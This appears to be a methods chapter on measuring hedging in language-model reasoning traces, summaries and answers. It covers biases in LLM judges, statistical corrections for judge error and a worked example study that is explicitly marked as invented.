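The best-known study of the grading problem is already dated, because its judges are from 2024 or earlier. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested whether language models mark down correct answers for sounding unsure. GPT-4o wrote two extra versions of each of 2,000 answers to factual questions, one with a hedge such as "I'm not sure, but" and one with a confident phrase such as "I am confident that". People checked the edits and whether each answer was correct. Five judges then compared every version with a reference answer. The table gives the share of GPT-4's correct answers that each judge accepted.

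| Judge | Plain answer | Same answer with a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |
| Llama-3-8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama-3-70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |

GPT-4o lost 19 points and the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo lost only 5, although the researchers conclude that more capable judges are more robust. The loss also depended on which system wrote the answers. GPT-4o lost only 6.6 points on correct answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot.

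Hedging barely affected the human judges' accuracy. Nine people graded 100 answers, with three people grading each version, and they were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones. The sample mixed right and wrong answers, so it should be compared with GPT-4o's accuracy on both kinds together, which fell by about 10 points. A hundred answers are too few to rule out a small human bias, but the result makes a bias as large as GPT-4o's unlikely.

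A judge like this can make hedges look informative when they aren't. Suppose a model is right 70% of the time whether or not it hedges. If the judge made errors at the same rates as GPT-4o did on GPT-4's answers, the model's plain answers would appear to be right 70% of the time and its hedged answers 55%. An evaluator would conclude that the model hedges when it is more likely to be wrong. A model that hedged often would also look less accurate than an equally accurate model that never hedged.

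Evidence on newer judges is less direct because it concerns tone rather than hedging. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested five language-model judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, alongside GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The judges chose the better of two answers, then chose again after the researchers added an irrelevant feature to one of them. The newer judges reacted to a cheerful, sad, angry or fearful tone at least as much as the older ones. Rewriting the answers to change their tone may have made some less clear, but the result gives no reason to assume that current judges ignore how an answer sounds.

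The simplest protection is to remove the wording before grading. In the letter example, the grader needs only the model's date, "1924", and the correct one. Giving the grader a reference answer seems to help too. Llama-3-70B lost only 3 points in the table above, where it had a reference answer. But when the same researchers asked it to choose between answers from GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo, it preferred GPT-4o's answers 58.6% of the time, and only 22.8% of the time after the researchers added hedges to GPT-4o's answers.

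### Checking uncertainty scores against people

For the second job, the judge has to score the wording itself, so the evaluator can't remove it and has to check the judge's scores against human scores instead. Gani and colleagues did this for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the model that rated decisiveness in their study.

The judge's scores were compared with human ratings on two sets of texts. The first contained 300 short factual answers with hedges from a survey of how people interpret probability words. The second contained 759 longer texts that people had rated for assertiveness. The Pearson correlation between the judge's scores and the human ratings was 0.884 on the short texts and 0.629 on the long ones. Squaring these correlations shows that the judge's scores account for about 78% of the variation in human ratings on the short texts and about 40% on the long ones.

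The short-text result may overstate the judge's accuracy. The judge's prompt contains worked examples with scores, and several of them seem to come from the same survey, such as 0.129 for "little chance", which would mean the prompt included some of the answers. The validation also included no human ratings of reasoning steps, which the judge later scored.

Small changes in procedure can also matter. A cheaper version of the judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, had a correlation of 0.436 on the short texts when it scored them one at a time and 0.827 when it scored 20 in one prompt. Gani and colleagues also ran their judge without reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that judges that reasoned before their verdict resisted every tested bias better, so switching reasoning on is worth trying.

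A judge's scores can correlate highly with people's and still distort a comparison between views. If a judge scored every trace 0.2 too low and every answer correctly, its correlation with people's scores would be perfect within each view, but traces would look more doubtful than they are. The evaluator should therefore also report the average difference between the judge's scores and people's, separately for traces, summaries and answers.

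### Judges with different definitions

Two judges can also disagree because they are looking for different things. Young, who ran the study of misleading hints described earlier, tested this in a companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026). That paper uses "faithful" differently, to mean that a model's trace acknowledges a hint that changed its answer.

He applied three classifiers to the same 10,276 cases from 12 models. The first searched for 38 word patterns. The second added a panel of three language models, which voted on the cases where the search found nothing. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, which judged whether the hint had served as a reason for the answer.

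| Share of traces classed as faithful | Word patterns | Patterns and panel | Claude Sonnet 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 models | 74.4% | 82.6% | 69.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5% | 98.9% | 68.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 91.6% | 94.8% | 74.8% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5% | 71.9% | 81.0% |

The overall figure for word patterns is doubtful, because Young's breakdown by type of hint implies about 82%. The overall figures for the other two classifiers agree with that breakdown. Between those two classifiers, the result for Qwen3.5-27B differs by 30.6 points and the model drops from first place to seventh, while OLMo-3.1-32B rises from ninth to third.

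The gap between these two classifiers was widest for hints where someone, such as a professor, suggested an answer. The panel version classed 97.3% of these traces as faithful, and Sonnet classed 53.9%. In a typical case, the model noted that the professor had suggested B, worked through the problem and also arrived at B. The word search counted the mention, whereas Sonnet concluded that the model had reached B through its own analysis. Both readings are defensible, and Young had no human labels to help decide between them.

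A judge of uncertainty must also choose which doubts to count. If a trace lists the 1920s and the 1930s as possibilities before settling firmly on 1924, one judge may count the early doubt, while another counts only doubt that remains at the end. Traces contain many doubts that the model later resolves, and answers contain few, so the definition affects comparisons between traces and answers more than comparisons among answers. The evaluator should state the chosen definition in the judge's prompt and, for traces, report results under both definitions.

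### Correcting for missed and invented hedges

Even with a clear definition, a judge may miss more hedges in one view than in another. Two rates describe its errors. Sensitivity is the share of hedged texts it marks as hedged, and specificity is the share of unhedged texts it marks as unhedged.

Suppose 40% of the texts in both the visible and the summarised regimes contain a hedge. The judge reads traces in the visible regime and summaries in the summarised one, and summaries tend to express doubt in ways the judge overlooks.

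| | Traces | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| True share with a hedge | 40% | 40% |
| Judge's sensitivity | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Judge's specificity | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Hedged texts it catches | 0.40 × 0.90 = 36% | 0.40 × 0.60 = 24% |
| Unhedged texts it marks by mistake | 0.60 × 0.10 = 6% | 0.60 × 0.05 = 3% |
| Share it reports | 42% | 27% |

The judge reports a 15-point gap between regimes that express the same amount of doubt. If the evaluator knows both error rates, she can work backwards:

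corrected share = (observed + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For traces, this gives (0.42 + 0.90 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.32 / 0.80, or 40%. For summaries, it gives (0.27 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.60 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.22 / 0.55, also 40%. Epidemiologists use the same formula to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

To find the error rates, she needs people to label a random sample of the texts without seeing the judge's verdicts. She needs a separate sample for each view. If she applied the traces' error rates to the summaries, the corrected share would be 0.17 / 0.80, or about 21%, which is further from the truth than the uncorrected 27%. She also needs a separate sample for each model family, because a judge, like a fixed list of hedges, may detect one family's expressions of doubt more easily than another's. If she compares only answers,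 one sample per family is enough.

The correction removes the bias but adds uncertainty. Suppose the judge scores 500 summaries and people label 200 others, 80 of which contain a hedge. The 95% margin of error is about 4 points on the raw estimate of 27% and about 11 points on the corrected estimate of 40%. The 200 human labels alone also give 40%, with a margin of about 7 points, so with a judge this weak, a researcher would do better to use only the human labels.

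A judge is more useful when it is accurate and scores many texts. With the error rates for traces, 200 labels and 5,000 scored traces, the margin is about 5.5 points. As the sum of the judge's sensitivity and specificity approaches 1, its performance approaches chance and the correction formula breaks down. The correction applies only to the version of the judge and the prompt that the researcher tested, so she has to keep both fixed.

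### Judges and their own model family

A judge may treat text from its own model family differently. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had models from four open-weight families (Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Yi 1.5) choose between answers in 9,312 comparisons. No model judged its own answers, but some answers came from another model in the judge's family.

To separate favouritism from answer quality, Awuni and colleagues kept the answers fixed and compared the judges. Counting ties as half, the Qwen judge preferred Qwen's answers 62.0% of the time and the other judges did so 54.4% of the time, a lift of 7.6 points. The lift was also 7.6 points for Yi, 8.4 for Gemma and 3.4 for Llama. Comparing a single judge's support for different families' answers is misleading because the answers differ in quality. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than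 the other families' answers, while the Yi judge showed almost no difference, but Qwen's answers were the best of the four and Yi's the worst.

Other results are weaker. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge favoured its own family by 3.8 points and a Llama judge by 2.6, but a Qwen judge scored its own family 2.8 points lower than the other judges did. *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety test that uses leading models as judges, found no strong pattern of family favouritism. An effect of several points is plausible for smaller open models, but we can't assume it for every judge.

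All three studies asked judges which answers were better or more acceptable, not how unsure they sounded. When judges score uncertainty, the bias could raise or lower the scores they give their own model family. A judge might detect its own family's hedges more easily, or it might treat the phrasing as ordinary and miss them.

Holding the texts fixed still works. Suppose a judge from family A finds hedges in 30% of A's answers and 30% of B's, while a judge from family B finds them in 36% of A's and 26% of B's. Both judges read the same answers, so the difference between no gap and a 10-point gap must come from the judges. Each judge finds fewer hedges in its own family's answers than the other judge does. Only human labels can show which judge is closer to the truth, or whether both are wrong.

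### Judges and longer texts

In tests by Lukassen and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured padded answers, but all five judges from 2026 penalised them, so the warning that judges prefer longer answers is partly out of date. Benchmarks can miss this change because they usually pad the worse answer, which makes a judge that penalises padding look accurate. They found the bias by padding the better answer too. An evaluator testing how hedges affect a grader's scores should likewise add them to both right and wrong answers.

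When a judge scores texts for uncertainty, a longer text has more chances to contain a hedge. Giving the judge excerpts of equal length removes this difference, but the evaluator then has to choose which part of a long trace to use. The first 150 words may restate the question, and the last 150 may come after the model has settled on its answer. Drawing several excerpts at random from each trace and averaging their scores is safer. The average still describes a typical passage, and someone who reads the whole trace may get a quite different impression.

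### Blinding, restyling and panels

The evaluator should always hide the models' names, which is easy to do. *The Silent Judge* (2025) attached false labels to answers and found that judges favoured answers labelled as written in 2025 over those labelled as written in 1950, and answers attributed to an expert over those attributed to an ordinary person. The judges never mentioned the labels in their explanations, so reading the explanations would not have exposed the bias. Lukassen and colleagues found no such bias from well-known model names in the 2026 language-model judges. But telling a judge that a text is its own or another model's may still bias its judgement, as *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) describes.

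Blinding the judge doesn't hide a text's style. Awuni and colleagues found that judges could predict text from their own model family more easily, and that this familiarity was closely associated with their favouritism towards it. A raw trace is also easy to tell from a polished answer, so the judge can often identify which view it was given.

Having another model rewrite everything in one style may help the evaluator grade correctness, if the rewrites preserve the facts, but it is a poor idea for scoring uncertainty. About half the paraphrases in the study by Belem and colleagues changed how certain a finding sounded, so the judge's scores would partly reflect the rewriter's wording.

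Pairs of texts that differ only in their hedges are a better test. The evaluator takes a plain answer, adds a hedge and gives both versions to the judge separately. The hedge should change the uncertainty score but not the correctness grade. She also needs to submit some unchanged answers twice, since judges sometimes grade the same answer differently. Lukassen and colleagues subtract this noise from their results. If adding a hedge changes 12% of correctness grades and resubmitting unchanged answers changes 4%, the hedge accounts for about 8 percentage points.

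Such pairs can reveal a bad judge, but they can't provide the error rates needed for the correction. An inserted "I'm not sure, but" is easier to spot than a natural doubt spread over two sentences, so the pairs will probably overestimate the judge's sensitivity to natural doubts.

Using judges from several model families reduces the influence of any one family's preferences. In the study by Awuni and colleagues, changing the panel's make-up altered 18.5% of outcomes compared with a panel balanced across families. A second opinion from the same family is less useful. *Chain-of-Models* (2026), which had one model audit another's verdicts, found that an auditor from the same family recovered only part of the accuracy lost to bias, and that the best auditor from another family depended on the type of bias.

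Panels can't correct mistakes that all their members make. If three judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 97% of the time. If they err on the same texts, it is still right only 90% of the time. Lukassen and colleagues compared the 2026 language-model judges with a different kind of judge, which returns a probability for each option instead of writing text. How easily a given prompt could change the verdict correlated at 0.95 between the two kinds. Agreement within a panel is therefore weak evidence that the panel is right, and evaluators should check its verdicts against human labels, as they would a single judge's.

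### How the view affects people

Human readers are also influenced by how much of a model's reasoning they see. In a preregistered experiment reported in *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved ten logic problems from a law-school admission test with help from an AI. One group saw only the AI's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw the full trace before they could reveal the answer.

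| | Answer only | Summary | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 187 | 189 | 183 |
| Trust in the AI (1 to 5) | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |
| Problems solved | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Problems they thought they had solved | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Overestimate | 1.74 | 1.96 | 2.44 |

Summaries raised trust by 0.22 points without helping people solve more problems. This is the cleanest comparison because GPT-5 supplied the answers in both groups. The full traces came from gpt-oss-20b because GPT-5's are hidden, so the third group differed in both the model used and how much reasoning people saw. Fernandes and colleagues chose problems on which the two models scored equally, five out of ten, but the models' explanations could still have differed in quality.

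People who saw full traces overestimated their performance the most because they solved fewer problems than the answer-only group but gave almost the same estimates. The study therefore shows that they didn't notice they were doing worse, not that long traces make people more confident in themselves.

*Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) also found that people respond differently to traces and summaries. Participants rated DeepSeek-R1's traces as the hardest to follow of the kinds they saw, and found summaries of them easier to understand and apparently more faithful.

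Neither study asked people how unsure the AI sounded, but both suggest a risk in using human labels. If a summary makes a model seem more trustworthy, a person asked for an overall impression may rate the summary as more certain than a trace with the same doubts. The evaluator can reduce this risk by asking people to mark the exact words that express doubt. She should also assign the texts at random, so that the same people label all three views, and have at least two people label each text to see how often they agree.

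## A worked comparison with all the controls

In the study below, an evaluator finds that models with visible reasoning hedge 30 percentage points more often than other models, then applies the controls one at a time. The study and its numbers are invented, but the formulas and published guidance are real.

### The question and the quantity

She wants to know whether models hedge more in their answers when their developers publish the reasoning traces. She takes the average share of hedged answers in the model families with visible traces and subtracts the average share in the other families, with all the models reasoning for about the same length.

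She also has to decide how far the result should extend. NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 announcement from the US standards agency, distinguishes accuracy on a benchmark's own questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in accuracy on the benchmark but not on the wider population. She has to make the same choice for hedging, and decide whether her conclusion covers only the tested families or families in general.

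### Models, questions and runs

She picks four visible families, two summarised ones and two opaque ones, with two released models from each. The summarised and opaque families form the "withheld" group. Independent families are hard to find. Olmo 3 Think learned from DeepSeek's and Qwen's traces, so it can't be a third visible family alongside them, and using both gpt-oss and GPT-6 would put OpenAI in both the visible and withheld groups. Olmo is more useful as one of two series of checkpoints for measuring the effect of tuning.

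She uses 600 questions. Of these, 450 have answers, and 150 are unanswerable versions of those questions with an essential detail removed. She splits the answerable questions equally into easy, medium and hard, based on how often pilot models from outside the study get them right. The question writers' own difficulty labels would be a poor guide, since NIST found that such labels were only weakly related to difficulty for 22 language models on a graduate-level science test.

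Every model answers each question eight times, using the same prompt and its default temperature. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise. In one of his examples, lowering it tripled the variance between questions, which repeated runs can't reduce.

At their default settings, the withheld models average 8,000 reasoning tokens per answer and the visible ones 5,000. She therefore runs the visible models again at settings that raise their average to about 8,000. She finds these settings using pilot questions, because *Best Practice* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, tells evaluators to adjust settings on separate data from the data they report. She also runs the models with reasoning turned off where they allow it.

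The judge comes from outside the eight families. To measure the judge's error rates, people label 200 answers from each family without seeing its verdicts.

### How many questions and how many families

Miller gives a formula for the number of questions needed to compare two models:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (ω² + σ²/K + σ²/K) / δ²

Here δ is the smallest difference worth detecting, and K is the number of runs per question. The term ω² is the variance across questions of the difference between the two models' hedging rates, and σ² is each model's variance between runs on one question. The formula allows a different σ² and K for each model. The constants 1.96 and 0.84 give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference at the usual 5% threshold.

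Suppose pilot runs suggest that ω² is 0.08 and σ² is 0.14. Detecting a 5-point difference then takes about 1,130 questions with one run each, or about 360 with eight runs each. With 600 questions and eight runs each, she can detect a difference of 3.9 points. If she had an unlimited supply of good questions, she could detect a smaller difference by spreading the same number of runs over more questions, but she needs the repeated runs anyway to estimate intrinsic confidence.

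Real evaluations also benefit from repeated runs and from comparing models question by question. In *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, Wang (2025) analyses a programming test with 164 questions. Two models had to differ by 11 points to be distinguishable when their scores were treated as separate samples, but by only 2 to 4 points when the questions were paired and several runs were averaged. These figures are for accuracy, so she still needs pilot data on hedging.

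Eight answers to one question are not eight independent observations. The design effect measures how much this inflates the variance of a model's average:

design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1)

In this formula, m is the number of answers per question and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same question. If ρ is 0.36 and m is 8, the design effect is about 3.5. The correct standard error is then about 1.9 (√3.5) times what she would get by treating a model's 4,800 answers as independent.

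She avoids this mistake by averaging the eight runs for each question first. Each unanswerable question also resembles the question she made it from, so she treats the two as one cluster when she calculates standard errors. On a reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the unclustered one.

The number of families is a much tighter limit. If hedging rates vary among families in the same group with a standard deviation of 9 points, a comparison with four families per group can reliably detect only gaps of about 21 points or more. Detecting a gap of 7 points would take about 26 families per group, which is probably more than exist.

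Standard methods also produce too many false positives with so few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, puts the rate at 8–12% instead of 5% for panels of 11 to 20 models. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (Lin, 2025) recommends bias-corrected methods or sensitivity analyses in this situation.

Power calculations can easily use the wrong unit. *Code-Anchored Review Feedback Improves Correctness and Lowers Hosted Editing Cost* (2026) planned its power around repeated runs of 36 programming tasks. The analysis later used the task as its unit, so the planned power no longer applied, and the paper instead reported the smallest effects it could have detected. Our evaluator should calculate the smallest detectable effects with the family as the unit before collecting any data.

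### The regression

One regression can use all the texts together. Let p be the probability that a text really contains a hedge:

log[p / (1 − p)] = view × reasoning + stage + regime + (1 | family) + (1 | model) + (1 | question) + (1 | model:question) + (1 | run)

P(judge marks a hedge) = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The second line applies the judge correction in reverse, with separate error rates for each family and view, so that the regression can estimate real hedges from the judge's imperfect marks. The term view × reasoning includes the separate effects of view and reasoning as well as their interaction.

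| Term | What it measures | Which models can supply the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| View | How hedging differs between the trace, the summary and the answer | Open models only, apart from official summaries against answers |
| Reasoning | The effect of turning reasoning off or matching its length | Open models, and closed ones with suitable settings |
| View × reasoning | Whether longer reasoning affects traces and answers differently | Open models only |
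| Stage | How hedging changes from one training stage to the next | Open checkpoint ladders only |
| Regime | The gap that remains between visible and withheld models | Both groups together |
| Family and model | Habits shared by a family, and each model's own habits | Both groups |
| Question | How much a question invites hedging from every model | Both groups |
| Model:question | A model's tendency to hedge a particular question in all its runs | Both groups |
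| Run | Similarity between the trace, summary and answer from one run | Models with more than one view |

All the released models count as final-stage, so the stage effect comes entirely from the ladders. If models with withheld reasoning had systematically heavier tuning, the regime term would include the effect of that difference.

The comparison needs both a family term and a model term. In *Sixteen models, fewer than two voices* (2026), answers varied about half as much among models from the same family as among models from different families, but a model's family didn't reliably predict how far its answers were from the consensus.

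Leaving out the question terms would also be a mistake. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* reports that the standard error of a comparison between two models was 0.0157 when questions were grouped only by subject, and fell to 0.0130 when a term for each question was added.

The reasoning term records the setting she assigned rather than the number of tokens in each reply, because that number also depends on how hard the question is. For a similar reason, *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026), a preregistered study, replaced its main variable, the number of steps a model took, with the randomly assigned length.

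She should convert the results back into percentage points, because odds ratios from mixed models are easy to misread. When Sadi and colleagues removed the subject of a question, the odds ratio for the rise in errors was 1.69 in the pooled data and 4.12 in the mixed model. The two ratios differed largely because the questions varied so much in difficulty.

### From 30 points to 7

The table shows how the gap changes as she adds each control.

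| What the judge scores | Visible | Withheld | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything the developer returns | 69% | 39% | 30 points |
| Answers alone | 41% | 29% | 12 points |
| Answers alone, with matched effort | 38% | 29% | 9 points |
| The same answers, after judge correction | 35% | 28% | 7 points |

In the first row, the judge reads full traces for the visible families, but only summaries or answers for the others. Restricting the judge to answers removes 18 points. The visible models then hedge slightly less when they reason for longer, which removes another 3 points.

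The last 2 points come from the judge's errors. The judge correctly identifies 90% of the hedged answers in both groups, but it also marks as hedged 10% of the unhedged answers from models with visible reasoning and 5% of those from models with withheld reasoning. The corrected shares of hedged answers are (0.38 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80, or 35%, for visible reasoning and (0.29 + 0.95 − 1) / 0.85, or 28%, for withheld reasoning.

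Correcting for the judge's errors can widen a gap as well as shrink it. If the judge had wrongly marked 10% of the unhedged answers in each group as hedged, the correction would have widened the gap from 9 points to 11.

### Why the order matters

The estimate that the view explains 18 of the 30 points, or 60%, depends on the order in which she applied the controls. If she had matched reasoning effort first, while the judge was still reading everything, the visible models' longer traces would have raised the share of hedged texts from 69% to 75%.

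| Gap between the groups | Default effort | Matched effort |
|---|---|---|
| Everything returned | 30 points | 36 points |
| Answers alone | 12 points | 9 points |

In this order, matching effort adds 6 points to the gap and switching to answers removes 27, or 90% of the original gap. Both orders end at 9 points, but the share assigned to each control depends on the order. Matching effort narrows the gap in the other order, but here it widens the gap because the difference in effort was hiding part of it.

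Averaging the two orders would attribute 22.5 points to the view and −1.5 to effort. Those figures add up correctly, but they hide that longer reasoning has opposite effects on traces and answers, so she should publish the whole table instead. Adding judge correction as a third control gives eight cells and six possible orders, and she would need human labels for the traces and summaries as well as the answers.

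### What the remaining gap supports

After all the corrections, the four model families with visible reasoning hedge in 24%, 31%, 38% and 47% of their answers, and the four with withheld reasoning hedge in 18%, 25%, 31% and 38%. The averages are 35% and 28%, but the groups overlap heavily.

For these eight families, the margin of error on the 7-point gap is about 4 points, mostly because of the limited number of human labels. The gap is therefore probably real for these families. For families in general, the 95% interval runs from −9 to 23 points. A permutation test gives a p-value of 0.43, because 30 of the 70 ways to divide the families produce a gap at least as large.

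She then compares the gap with the effect of tuning. On her first checkpoint ladder, the share of hedged answers is 36% after fine-tuning, 27% after preference training and 29% after reinforcement learning. The largest difference between stages is 9 points on this ladder and 7 on the second. Allowing 9 points either way for tuning puts the gap between −2 and 16 points.

She shouldn't add this allowance to the interval for families in general, because the spread among families already includes differences in tuning. The allowance covers the separate possibility that the withheld developers, as a group, tune their models differently.

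She could conclude: "On these questions, the four visible families hedged more often in their answers than the four withheld families, by about 7 points. Most of the original 30-point gap disappeared when the judge read the same part of each model's output. The remaining gap is smaller than the largest change between training stages in our open models, and eight families are too few to show that transparency caused it."

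### Preregistration, and results that would count against an effect

She could already run this study in 36 versions by combining three definitions of a hedge, two rules for refusals, three ways of matching effort and two judges. If she ran them all, she could probably find one with a striking gap and publish only that one.

Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, shows how much the choice of model, prompt, question and analysis rule can affect a result. She tested whether an irrelevant number pulls a model's estimates towards it, using 2,430 combinations of these choices. Depending on the combination, the pull was stronger than it usually is in people, absent or reversed.

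Under Vaccaro's template, researchers register exact model versions, complete prompts, reasoning budgets, the judge's version and prompt, and the rule for refusals. They also report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand, since someone could otherwise search for a good result and register only the version that produced it. One objection is that preregistration has little benefit when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro replies that this makes preregistration more necessary, because researchers can run so many experiments. This seems right, especially for a study with as many defensible choices as this one.

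The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, also calls preregistration best practice. It recommends power analysis, repeated runs and checking judges against human labels. However, its guidance excludes tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way, and a hedging study is a test of this kind. The guidance builds on a US draft for automated benchmarks, which NIST opened for comment until 31 March 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. Neither document was written for hedging studies, but most of the advice still applies.

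The registration should list the results that would count against a transparency effect:

- The gap disappears, or reverses, when the judge reads only the answers.
- Visible and withheld models from the same developer, with similar size, age and tuning, hedge equally often.
- A developer stops publishing traces, and its models' hedging changes no more than that of a developer whose policy stayed the same.
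- Leaving out one family removes the gap.
- The next models from the same families show no gap.

She can arrange the last test in advance. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (2026) evaluated 14 existing models, registered the full protocol, and then applied it to six models that came out later. She could use newer models from the same eight families to test whether the gap lasts, but they wouldn't add independent families.

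A non-significant result wouldn't show that transparency has no effect. If she considers differences under 5 points unimportant, she could call the effect negligible only if the whole interval lay between −5 and 5. Her interval of −9 to 23 is far too wide for that.

### What to report

A reader should be able to recalculate the main result and see which choices affected it. The report should include:

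- The question, and whether the conclusion covers only these families or families in general.
- Each model's exact version, provider, test dates and regime, and the text it returned.
- The complete prompts, the assigned reasoning settings and the average number of reasoning tokens.
- Hedging rates for every family, view and effort setting, including the raw comparison.
- Refusals, requests for missing information, and replies cut off by a length limit, each counted separately. She should also report the share of replies that either hedge or decline, because a model that declines its doubtful questions has fewer left to hedge.
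- The judge's version and prompt, and its error rates for each family and view.
- The numbers of families, models, questions and runs, with the correlation among answers to the same question.
- The smallest gap the study could detect between two models and between two regimes.
- Results from every checkpoint ladder, and the tuning effect that would erase the gap.
- The preregistration, every departure from it, and the saved outputs of both the models and the judge.

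### A cheaper version

The full study needs about 800 million reasoning tokens for its default and matched runs alone. A small team can answer a narrower question with four models from different families, two whose reasoning is visible and two whose reasoning is withheld. The team asks each model the same 250 questions once, at settings that produce similar average token counts, and keeps only the answers.

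Two people then mark the hedges in all 1,000 answers without seeing the models' names. At half a minute per answer, this takes each person a little over eight hours, and the team needs no automated judge or correction for a judge's errors. Testing three checkpoints from one open ladder on the same questions adds 750 answers, or about six hours of work per person.

Four models allow six pairwise comparisons, so the team needs to correct for multiple testing. In a simulation with four equally good models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* found at least one false difference 19% of the time without a correction and about 4% of the time with one. *evalci* (2026) describes a Python library for these corrections, clustered standard errors and power calculations.

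With the variances assumed earlier, the smaller study can detect a difference of about 13 points between two models after the correction, so it would probably miss a 7-point gap. The team can still score the visible models' saved traces on 100 of the questions and compare them with the answers to see how much of a raw gap comes from what the judge reads. The conclusions should name the four models and make no claim about visible and withheld reasoning in general.
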